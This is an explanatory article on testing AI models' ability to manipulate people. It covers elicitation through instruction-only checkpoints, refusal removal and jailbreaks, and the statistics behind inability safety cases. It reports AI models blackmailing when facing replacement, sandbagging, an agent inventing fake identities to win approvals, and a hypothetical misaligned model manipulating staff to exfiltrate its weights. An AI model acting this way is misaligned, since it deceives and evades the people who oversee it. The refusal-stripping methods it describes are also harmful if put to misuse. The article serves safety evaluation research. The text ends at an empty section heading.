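# Getting a model to try its best at manipulation: instruction-only checkpoints, additional post-training and jailbreaks in dangerous-capability evaluation

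## What a manipulation test measures and why models hold back

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do something seriously harmful if it tried. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these tests before releasing a model, and so do public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The best-known tests cover biological weapons and hacking. Methods for testing whether a model can manipulate people are newer, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the standards for such tests as still nascent.

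A manipulation test usually puts the model in conversation with a person and records whether that person's beliefs or choices change. A model that declines the task changes neither, so it gets the same score as a model that tries hard but has no talent for manipulation. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* that these evaluations assume the model is doing its best, although developers typically train manipulative behaviour out of their models before release. An inability argument holds that a model is safe in some respect because it could not do the harm even if it tried. A low score gives little support to that argument unless the evaluator has dealt with the training against manipulation.

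### Manipulation and its neighbours

Philosophers do not agree on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It is easy to find cases that don't fit a given definition. Defining manipulation as hidden influence, for instance, excludes nagging and guilt trips, which people commonly call manipulative even though the target is almost certain to notice them.

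A working definition of manipulation, sufficient for testing, is influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) places it alongside rational persuasion, deception and coercion. Suppose Ana wants her colleague Ben to take her Saturday shift. If she points out that Saturdays pay double and that he has been short of money, she is using rational persuasion, because the reasons are true and Ben can weigh them. If she tells him that the manager has already approved the swap when she hasn't asked, she is deceiving him. If she threatens to report his late arrivals unless he agrees, she is coercing him. If she keeps sighing that he always lets her down until he says yes to stop feeling guilty, she is manipulating him, even though he may see what she is doing.

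Researchers define manipulation differently. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat deception as a type of manipulation but keep coercion separate, because a threat restricts a person's options and leaves their reasoning intact. Dassanayake and colleagues use a much wider taxonomy that includes bribes, threats, deception and even rational persuasion, because they are concerned with whether an AI system could get a company's employee to do something harmful by any means. A model that was good only at blackmail would count as a capable manipulator under the wider definition but not the narrower one, so readers of a manipulation score need to know which definition the graders used.

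### How a model learns to hold back

A released chatbot is trained in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated as sources of this data. Such a collection probably includes a good deal about manipulation; Dassanayake and colleagues mention social psychology and the frameworks that intelligence services use. Much of any ability a model has to manipulate people probably starts in pretraining.

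Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. The developer teaches the model to follow instructions, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text, and to refuse harmful requests. These are convenient to treat as two steps, instruction training and then refusal training, though in practice they overlap. Along the way, the developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots or checkpoints.

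Suppression of manipulation happens in post-training, and OpenAI has published an unusually clear account of the mechanism. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that the company's earlier models learned a boundary: comply fully if the request looks innocent, refuse outright if it looks malicious. For GPT-5 the company changed the reward. During training, one grader gives each reply a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, another gives it a helpfulness score *h* between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product:

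*r* = *h* × *s*

A reply that plainly breaks the content policy has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a reasoned refusal or a safer alternative. Suppose a user asks for a script that will frighten an elderly relative into changing a will. With invented numbers, a skilful script might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. An offer to help write an honest letter might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. Over many such comparisons, the model becomes more likely to offer the letter. The paper's own example is about firing circuits for fireworks, but this kind of reward should work the same way wherever a developer's policy forbids manipulative text.

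The change makes an evaluator's job harder, because flat refusals are easy to count and a model that is holding back may no longer refuse outright. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, separates explicit non-compliance ("I can't help with that") from implicit kinds that a reader has to infer. It also lists the phrases that tend to come with them: hedges, offers to change the subject, and reminders that the speaker is only an AI whose role is to provide objective information. A reply can include a reminder of this kind and then complete only part of the task.

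The model may also answer a request for one-sided advocacy with a balanced survey of both sides. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tests for this possibility by telling models to argue a simulated user into a belief, then sorting each reply as an attempt to persuade, a refusal, or an answer that makes no attempt. When told to promote a criminal use of fake online profiles, Qwen3-32b instead described how police use such profiles in sting operations, and the automated grader marked the reply as no attempt. A weak argument is harder to catch than any of these responses. The model argues the assigned side, so a grader may well record an attempt, but the argument is short, generic and full of the hedges that *You Shouldn't Have Asked* catalogues.

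These half-measures will probably become more common. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of post-training research that moves beyond bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives. Models also hold back inconsistently. Kowal and colleagues found in mid-2025 that many leading models would readily argue for harmful causes, including ones they always refused to assist directly. Jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model do what it was trained to refuse) made them even more willing. The jailbreak result suggests that refusal training leaves much of the underlying ability in place.

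### Capability, propensity and efficacy

Three quantities are easy to confuse. Capability is what the model could do at its best. Propensity is how often it uses manipulative techniques under given conditions, which an evaluator can estimate by reading transcripts. Efficacy is how much the model changes people's beliefs or actions compared with a control group, and measuring it requires human participants. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, by Anna Gausen of the AI Security Institute, draws on studies with nearly 100,000 participants.

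Propensity is a poor proxy for efficacy. In Google DeepMind's human studies, how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it swayed people. Propensity still matters in its own right. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the wrong done to someone by subverting their reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off.

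Evaluators can't observe a model's capability directly. They infer it from efficacy, and the inference holds only if the model made a real effort. In July 2026, Anthropic reported results from a test of running an online influence campaign. The fully trained version of Claude Opus 5 refused, which shows its propensity but not its capability. The evidence about capability came from a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with every request, which fell well below the level needed to run a campaign autonomously.

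Elicitation is the name for the steps an evaluator takes to make a model show the ability under test, and under-elicitation is a failure to draw out an ability the model has, so that the score comes out too low. There are three main routes:

- The evaluator can test a saved version of the model that learned to follow instructions but never learned to refuse.
- The evaluator can put the model through additional post-training aimed at manipulation or persuasion itself.
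- The evaluator can leave the model as it is and use prompts, from a plain instruction to pursue a persuasive goal to a jailbreak.

### Who would be manipulating whom

One of the two threats that motivate these tests is misuse, in which a person uses a model to manipulate other people for a scam, a political influence operation or recruitment to an extremist group. Scale matters as much as skill, since a model can hold thousands of conversations at once and a modest effect in each may be enough. Refusal training is a defence against misuse, but a determined user will try to get round it, so the developer needs to know how well the model can manipulate people when it doesn't refuse.

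The other threat is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal contrary to those of its developers or users, and that tries to influence the staff of the company that built it. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest that such a model could blackmail an employee with something it learned in conversation, offer an ambitious one a reward, or convince a sincere one that the model deserves its freedom. It could also gradually earn a safety team's trust with good work, then present each request for wider access as a way to speed up the research. Its aim might be to get a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, onto a server outside the company's control. Dassanayake and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement, though under the narrow definition of manipulation, blackmail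 counts as coercion instead.

This threat became less hypothetical in July 2026. Eastern Eye reported that, during a cybersecurity test at the AI Security Institute, an AI agent created fake identities to persuade people to approve its actions, without being specifically instructed to. In a statement quoted in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, the institute warned that harm may come from capable agents in internal research settings as well as from deliberate misuse. The incident is evidence of what an agent will attempt, but it doesn't show how well such attempts work on people.

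The threats require different tests. A study of strangers chatting for ten minutes provides fairly direct evidence about misuse, but weaker evidence about the manipulation of engineers who use a model every day, know a lot about it and have the authority to change its permissions.

### How persuasive models already are

The best measurement of persuasive ability so far comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), a study from the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.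 Nobody learned whether their partner was human.

The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of roughly 10,000 conversations in their careers. Another group consisted of talented amateurs selected through a tournament among 1,154 ordinary participants.

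| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them narrowed their deficit but didn't close it. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and messages of about 55 words, down from 294. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12, and across all the groups that number closely tracked persuasive effect. The slowed AI lost 4.2 points without refusing anything. A model whose training inclines it to brief, cautious replies might lose as much, and a manipulation test that only counted refusals would miss the loss.

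The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised money for over a period of years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no detectable effect on a new donation decision. The participants were also paid volunteers who gave a stranger 15 minutes of attention, which few campaigns can expect.

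These experiments measured persuasion, which need not be manipulation. The researchers told the models to supply information, or in the charity experiment to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which seems to be an appeal to reason. The distinction is less clear when the facts are wrong. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Akbulut and colleagues would count deliberately misrepresenting information to get round someone's judgement as manipulation, but false claims made carelessly are harder to classify. The experiments did not test guilt, flattery or false urgency, so they do not show whether a model told to use those methods would persuade people more than one told to inform them.

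## What a low score can prove

A high score on a manipulation test is easier to interpret than a low one. A high score shows that the model can manipulate people, at least in that controlled setting, whereas a low score may only mean that the test failed to elicit the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can set a lower limit on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which includes psychological manipulation among the capabilities to assess, makes the milder claim that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Developers still have to decide whether to release a model, and a low score is often the main evidence they have.

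### The inability argument, premise by premise

In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, companies justify a hazardous system with a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) distinguish the inability argument from two others. The inability argument is that the model could not do the harm even with no safeguards. A control argument is that it could not do the harm with the existing safeguards in place, and a trustworthiness argument is that it could but won't.

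*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on models' inability to cause harm, and that later ones would need other arguments as models improved. This has partly happened for persuasion. After the experiments in which an AI out-persuaded champion debaters, a developer can hardly claim that the best models are less persuasive than skilled people in a short text conversation. It might still claim that a model could not talk an engineer into switching off a monitoring system.

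Dassanayake and colleagues set out an inability argument for claims of this second kind. In their example, the harm is a model getting its own weights out of the company, and part of the safety case has to show that it won't do so by manipulating an employee. The direct version of the argument has several premises.

One requirement is that the evidence shows the model failing at every type of manipulation in the taxonomy, because bribery, flattery and lying call for different skills.

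Realism also matters. In one proposed test, a participant playing an employee works with an AI assistant on an ordinary job, such as debugging code. The assistant has a goal, hidden from the participant, that it can reach only if the participant does a particular thing, such as revealing a password. The act has to seem at least slightly suspicious, or the assistant could simply ask for it, but it can't be so unthinkable that no amount of manipulation would work. As of July 2025, nobody had tested a frontier model this way.

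The next assumption is that the model is doing its best. Dassanayake and colleagues offer the three elicitation routes as ways to satisfy it, but they don't say which route is enough for which claim. They add that the evaluator must also rule out sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

The last premise is the result itself, a success rate below a threshold the evaluator fixed in advance. If any earlier premise is false, even a success rate of zero doesn't support the conclusion.

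*Safety Cases* (2024), whose framework Dassanayake and colleagues adapted, sets a stricter standard for how hard developers must try to bring out an ability. Its standard inability argument requires the model to fail even after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) for the tested tasks, along with evidence that fine-tuning reliably brings the ability out. A developer who used only a jailbreak could cite one of the three routes in the newer framework but would not meet the older standard.

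### Looking for missing sub-skills

Dassanayake and colleagues also describe an indirect argument, in which the evaluator tests for skills that manipulation seems to require rather than for manipulation itself. They suggest situational awareness (the model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running), strategic planning, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe and want). A model that did badly enough on these would presumably be a poor manipulator.

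Indirect tests need no human participants, and a model has little reason to refuse a quiz about what a character in a story believes. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in biology. Only one of the four internal OpenAI benchmarks it used drew many refusals, because most of the questions were not openly malicious.

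Dassanayake and colleagues nevertheless rank indirect arguments lower, because they also assume that the list of sub-skills covers every way the model could manipulate someone. Strength in one skill may also make up for weakness in another, so a model that plans badly but reads people well could still succeed in a short conversation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on industry practice, draws a similar distinction for threats such as biological weapons. A bottleneck assessment looks for a skill that experts think the harm depends on. A threat simulation runs a large part of the scenario from end to end, so it works even if the experts chose the wrong bottleneck.

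Indirect evidence also goes out of date quickly. In mid-2025, Dassanayake and colleagues could cite frontier models' trouble with long-term planning and with nested beliefs (what one person thinks another person thinks). A developer would need new results for every new model.

### How many trials the threshold takes

As an example of a threshold for the direct argument, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Suppose the true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent. The chance that all *n* trials fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 99% confidence, a run with no successes must be so long that a model with a 0.1% success rate would produce it no more than 1% of the time:

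0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so *n* ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,603

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 4,603 trials without a success are enough to show with 99% confidence that the true success rate is no higher than 0.1%. At 95% confidence, 2,995 trials would be enough. More generally, *R-BED* (2026) shows that if none of *n* trials succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate at confidence *c* is 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*). One success in 4,603 trials would raise the 99% bound from 0.1% to about 0.14%.

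The threshold applies to each task separately, so a suite of ten tasks would need about 46,000 conversations. Akbulut and colleagues' nine studies of harmful manipulation had 10,101 participants in total. At one conversation each, that would be enough for only two tasks, even with no control group.

The calculation also works only for an outcome that almost never happens without manipulation, such as giving away a password. Akbulut and colleagues compared participants with a control group because people change their minds and make risky choices for other reasons too. Suppose 5% of people would make the targeted choice without any influence. To show with 99% confidence that the model raises that share by less than 0.1 percentage points, an evaluator would need about 514,000 people in each group, even if the two groups' results were identical. It is therefore impractical to show that a model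 falls below such a strict threshold on most measures of belief or choice.

Yet 0.1% is not especially strict for this harm. For the top-level claim that the model won't steal its own weights, Dassanayake and colleagues give an example risk limit of one in a million per year. If 0.1% of manipulation attempts succeeded, and each success led to the theft of the weights, the developer could stay within that limit only if the model made at most about one attempt every thousand years. Besides the inability test, the developer would also need evidence that the model rarely attempts manipulation, or that other defences would stop it after it had manipulated an employee.

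### When the model tries only some of the time

So far the calculation has treated every trial as a real attempt. Let *a* be the attempt rate, the share of trials in which the model tries to manipulate at all, and let *q* be the success rate when it tries. If the model never succeeds without trying, the observed success rate is

*p* = *a* × *q*

A low *p* can result from a low *q*, which an inability argument has to show, or from a low *a*, which is not evidence about ability. The table gives the 99% bound on *q* after 4,603 trials with no successes.

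| Attempt rate | Attempts made | Upper bound on success per attempt | Trials needed for a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,603 | 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 50% | about 2,300 | 0.2% | about 9,200 |
| 10% | about 460 | 1% | about 46,000 |
| 1% | about 46 | 9.5% | about 460,000 |
| 0% | 0 | none | no number is enough |

If the model tries in only 10% of trials, the same data are consistent with a success rate per attempt ten times the rate per trial. This matters once someone can make the model try every time. In 10,000 conversations, a 0.1% success rate would mean about 10 victims, and a 1% rate about 100.

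The released version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one biology benchmark because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it passed the human expert baseline on the same benchmark. They attribute the gains from this training partly to the end of refusals and partly to improved ability, so the higher score partly reflects ability that the released model lacked.

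Kaur frames the problem as how far a result should change someone's mind. Suppose a red team, a group that attacks a model to test it, would get harmful behaviour out of a dangerous model 90% of the time and out of an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were (0.1 divided by 0.9). Now suppose refusals block nine in ten of the team's campaigns against either kind of model. The two success rates drop to 9% and 1%, and a failure lowers the odds by only about 8%.

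The bounds in the table depend on two assumptions. The first is that the trials are independent. A hundred messages from a red-teamer, each adapted to the last reply, therefore count as one trial. Separate test conversations often share a script, steering prompt or participant, which makes their results correlated. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of conversations in each such group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With ten conversations per script and a correlation of 0.1, 4,603 trials count as roughly 2,400 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.19%.

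Published counts often don't meet this standard. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited safety results from several developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs at a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks that were each tried 30 times, so neither can be treated as a count of independent trials. A reported 0% with no denominator gives no bound on the true rate.

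The second assumption is that the attempts the model withheld would have been no more effective than the ones it made. This is doubtful because developers train models to refuse the most harmful requests, so a model may agree to write a pushy sales pitch but refuse to exploit a lonely person's fears. Most of its 460 attempts would then be sales pitches, and their failure would be weak evidence about the approach it declined to use. Evaluators can partly check for this by reporting the attempt rate for each task and technique instead of a single average.

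### Too little elicitation and too much

Insufficient elicitation makes a low score unreliable, but not a high one. If a model manipulates people after a single plain instruction, the evaluator doesn't need stronger elicitation to show that it can. Cybersecurity gives the clearest example of how large the possible error is. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaws. With better tools and instructions, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

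Excessive elicitation can make a model seem more dangerous than it would be in an amateur's hands. Suppose an evaluator trains a model on thousands of transcripts of successful scams and the model then defrauds people. The training may have given it a new ability that an ordinary scammer could not have taught it. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice would have. A high score after such training shows what experts can train the model to do, but it is weaker evidence about what the model would do for an amateur.

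A low score after heavy elicitation is about the strongest evidence these evaluations can give that a model lacks a dangerous capability, provided the training hasn't damaged its other abilities. OpenAI relied on this reasoning for gpt-oss. Even after training for biology and hacking, the model did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its high-risk threshold. This result contributed to the decision to release the weights.

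An evaluator who can't get the amount of elicitation exactly right should therefore use too much when arguing that a model is safe and too little when arguing that it is dangerous, so that the error makes the claim harder to establish. Kaur's rule for release decisions considers how bad each mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model would be a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and the odds start out even, the evidence has to shift them by a factor of a hundred. Evidence that strong for a harm rate of 0.05% rather than 0.1% takes 9,204 trials with no harm.

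### Testing with or without safeguards

There is a reasonable case for testing the model as released, because people will use that version and its refusals prevent some harm. A scammer who gets a refusal may give up, and a test on an instruction-only checkpoint can't measure that benefit. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) adds that testing with safeguards is worthwhile even for a model with no dangerous abilities, because it shows whether the same safeguards could hold back a more capable successor.

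Safeguards can disappear while the ability remains. New jailbreaks keep turning up, so a test of the released model gives only a lower bound on what a determined user could get from it. Customers may also be able to remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Bowen and colleagues report that in early 2025 Google let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models with no restrictions on the training data. Thieves could steal the weights of a closed model, and anyone can download those of an open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero with a modest amount of extra training and little loss of general ability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats capability tests under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before a developer releases weights.

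Refusal training mainly governs how a model responds when a user asks for something harmful. A misaligned model trying to gain wider permissions for its own purposes would act without being asked, so its refusals in a test are weak evidence of what it would do in that situation.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes some of these conditions in its example of a control argument, which assumes that nobody will modify the model to use its dangerous abilities and that nobody will steal the weights. The paper is less careful about inability, citing refusals produced by safety training as evidence that a system can't cause serious harm however people modify it. The gpt-oss experiment shows why that conclusion doesn't follow.

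Bowen and colleagues recommend reporting tests both with and without safeguards, since a developer's options depend on both results. If a model shows no dangerous ability without safeguards, an open release is probably safe. If it is dangerous but refuses reliably, the developer might offer it through a restricted service while guarding the weights closely. If it is dangerous and refuses poorly, the developer shouldn't deploy it in any form until the safeguards improve. When they reviewed practice in early 2025, they found that companies rarely tested both versions and that outside evaluators mostly worked with released models. Low scores from those outside tests could support a control argument, but they were weak evidence that a model lacked the ability.

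### How the threat sets the effort

How hard the evaluator has to try depends on who would be using the model, or whether the model would be acting for itself. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes finding the most a human adversary could get out of the model from finding the most the model might do on its own in deployment, though the two tasks use similar techniques.

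For human adversaries, the essay recommends comparing the red team's labour and skill with theirs. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model and is probably more skilled, but it can't stand in for the whole open-source community. Goemans and colleagues likewise accept limited elicitation if the threat is an unsophisticated attacker. For the most capable attackers, they want evaluators to keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work brings little improvement, and they warn that a state may have training data that evaluators lack.

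The evaluator therefore has to describe the attacker before choosing a route. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* advises against assuming unlimited resources and suggests attackers such as a thief who has the weights but little computing power or data for further training. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Developers don't always describe the attacker first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 50% on this criterion because it listed elicitation methods without linking them to what likely attackers would try.

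A romance scammer working alone has a chatbot account and whatever jailbreaks are circulating online. An evaluator may need only somewhat better prompts and jailbreaks than the scammer's to make a claim about that threat. A state running an influence operation could train an open-weight model on records of which messages changed people's minds, and an evaluator would learn little about the resulting model from a test that used only prompts.

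A misaligned model inside an AI company is the hardest case. It would have its own motive to manipulate, so the evaluator should assume an attempt rate of 100% and ask what the model could do with everything it knows. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators assessing misuse only need to find the abilities that people could draw out, whereas a model acting for itself might use abilities that no evaluator had discovered. Training on human examples may not reveal these abilities, because the model's best strategies may not be ones a person would demonstrate. For example, a model that had worked with an engineer for months might know better than anyone writing training examples what would change that engineer's mind.

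## Testing a version that was never trained to refuse

The most direct way to get a model to try its best at manipulation is to test a version that was never trained to refuse. The company may still have one among the checkpoints it saved during training. Experiments at OpenAI and elsewhere show that models with only instruction training sometimes refuse harmful requests, although Dassanayake and colleagues say they will not. The experiments also show that versions trained to comply with everything tend to differ from the released model in ways besides compliance.

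### Several kinds of model under one name

An instruction-only checkpoint only lacks refusal training, whereas developers have usually also given a helpful-only model extra training that rewards it for complying.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only version of GPT-4o in two steps. The company first removed safety-related queries and refusals from the post-training data, which alone would have produced something close to an instruction-only checkpoint. It then trained the model to answer every query, including requests for cruel insults and for dangerous or illegal instructions.

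Elsewhere, the term "helpful-only" covers different things. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 introduces the helpful-only version as one without any safeguards, but later describes the variant used in an influence-campaign test as having "reduced harmlessness training", which suggests that it still had some. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a summary of work at the research organisation FAR.AI, applies the term to finished open-weight models whose refusals the researchers later removed.

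Evaluators probably group these models together because they use them for the same purpose and because outsiders rarely know enough about the training to tell them apart. But the differences matter. A model that never had refusal training may still have learned to refuse elsewhere. Training a model to comply usually makes it refuse less, but may also change its character.

### Refusals without refusal training

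*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), a study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, tests the assumption directly. The researchers took open-weight base models, which have only been pretrained, and trained them on transcripts of harmless mathematics. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, which makes them very clean examples of instruction-only checkpoints. Some of them still often refused harmful requests.

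They most likely learned to refuse during pretraining, since the mathematics can't have taught them that. Text collected in recent years contains many conversations in which a chatbot refuses, and a model that learns to answer as an assistant may also learn to refuse. This explanation is an inference, but if it is right, the problem will grow as chatbots write more of the internet.

Wang and colleagues mention a similar result at OpenAI, where a helpful-only version of the reasoning model o3-mini, trained without safety data, still refused in some domains. It was often easier to jailbreak in those domains than the ordinary version. An evaluator with such a checkpoint might therefore also need a mild jailbreak.

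Training a model to comply doesn't always eliminate refusals either. On StrongREJECT, a widely used test of compliance with harmful prompts, the helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes refused, and the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 also did to some extent. Most of the other helpful-only models in the study complied with almost everything.

A checkpoint that never had refusal training may still refuse some requests. Those refusals would bias its manipulation score downwards, so an evaluator still has to count how often it attempts manipulation.

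### How much ability the refusals were hiding

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from FAR.AI, measures what changes when someone removes a finished model's refusals. It covers Meta's Llama-3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models. The first removal method is fine-tuning, either on harmful requests paired with compliant answers or on harmless examples, which can also weaken refusals. The second is refusal ablation, which edits the weights to suppress an internal pattern associated with refusing and needs no further training.

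The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while the versions with refusals removed complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing refusals made no significant difference at any size.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the two figures to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability:

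effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

A model with 85% accuracy scores about 0.04 if it complies with 5% of requests and about 0.81 if it complies with 95%. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, while the stripped models' scores rose with size, so the gap between them widened. A developer who tested only the original versions would have seen almost none of the increase.

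The quality of the models' writing sometimes declined. When an automated grader marked answers to 100 harmless trivia questions, the fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. The ablated models scored about the same as before. Manipulation depends on open-ended conversation, so a loss that multiple-choice questions did not reveal could still make a model seem worse at manipulation than it is.

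These experiments covered biology, chemistry and hacking, and the method doesn't transfer easily to manipulation. The researchers could read a model's preferred answer to a multiple-choice question from its probabilities, even if the model would have refused to give that answer in writing. Skill at manipulation can't be measured this way because it shows only in conversation. The estimate also assumes that a model handles dangerous requests as well as the harmless questions that stand in for them, and Dombrowski and colleagues warn that it will be too high if the model doesn't.

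### What compliance training does to a model's character

The helpful-only study looked at five existing models: Anthropic's helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5; Jinx, a helpful-only version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B; and an "abliterated" Qwen3.5 model, meaning one that had undergone refusal ablation. The researchers also trained their own versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on examples of complying with harmful prompts, mixed with mathematics problems to preserve general ability. Many of the same defects appeared in the existing models and the newly trained ones. The study did not measure manipulation, so anything below about effects on manipulation scores is inference.

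#### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues got the same result by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

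The researchers also suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, some of them malicious, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with the rest of their behaviour. Using a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable patterns, they found a pattern associated with toxic speech by morally dubious characters that was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this pattern made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the misaligned versions.

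In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it far from universal in 12 open-source models with between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters.

Examples of compliance with harmful requests are themselves harmful, so training on them could have the same effect, and in the helpful-only study it often did. Jinx's answers included suggestions of crimes, wishes for world domination and, occasionally, hallucinated instructions to ignore human laws and values. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much more rarely, and most of those expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Fine-tuning on the same amount of harmless data produced no egregious misalignment, which suggests that the compliance examples were responsible. Compliance training often did more damage to a base model than to one that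 had already been through safety training, so a model without safety training isn't necessarily the better starting point.

OpenAI found a milder case in a model it used for internal evaluations, the helpful-only GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues gave the model 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned behaviour, and 7% of its answers were misaligned. In about half of those, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked an innocent question about a problem in their life. Most of the rest were unsolicited insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. Nobody had known about the behaviour before, and the researchers think it probably generalised from the helpful-only training.

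Further training could make the misalignment worse. Fine-tuning the same model on harmless human-written data raised its rate of misaligned answers up to threefold, and most of these answers were of the same types as before. An evaluator who trains a helpful-only model to be more persuasive should look for a similar effect.

Emergent misalignment could bias a manipulation score in either direction. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the toxic pattern, the model answered like a comically evil character, and most people would presumably stop trusting it. A subtler version of the defect might raise the score, because the model would lie or threaten when instructed only to persuade. A model that already favors fewer restrictions might also argue for its own freedom more forcefully than the released version would, which matters in tests where it tries to influence an AI company's staff. The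 defect could also affect the control group, if the model insults people during what should be a neutral chat.

#### Regret after complying

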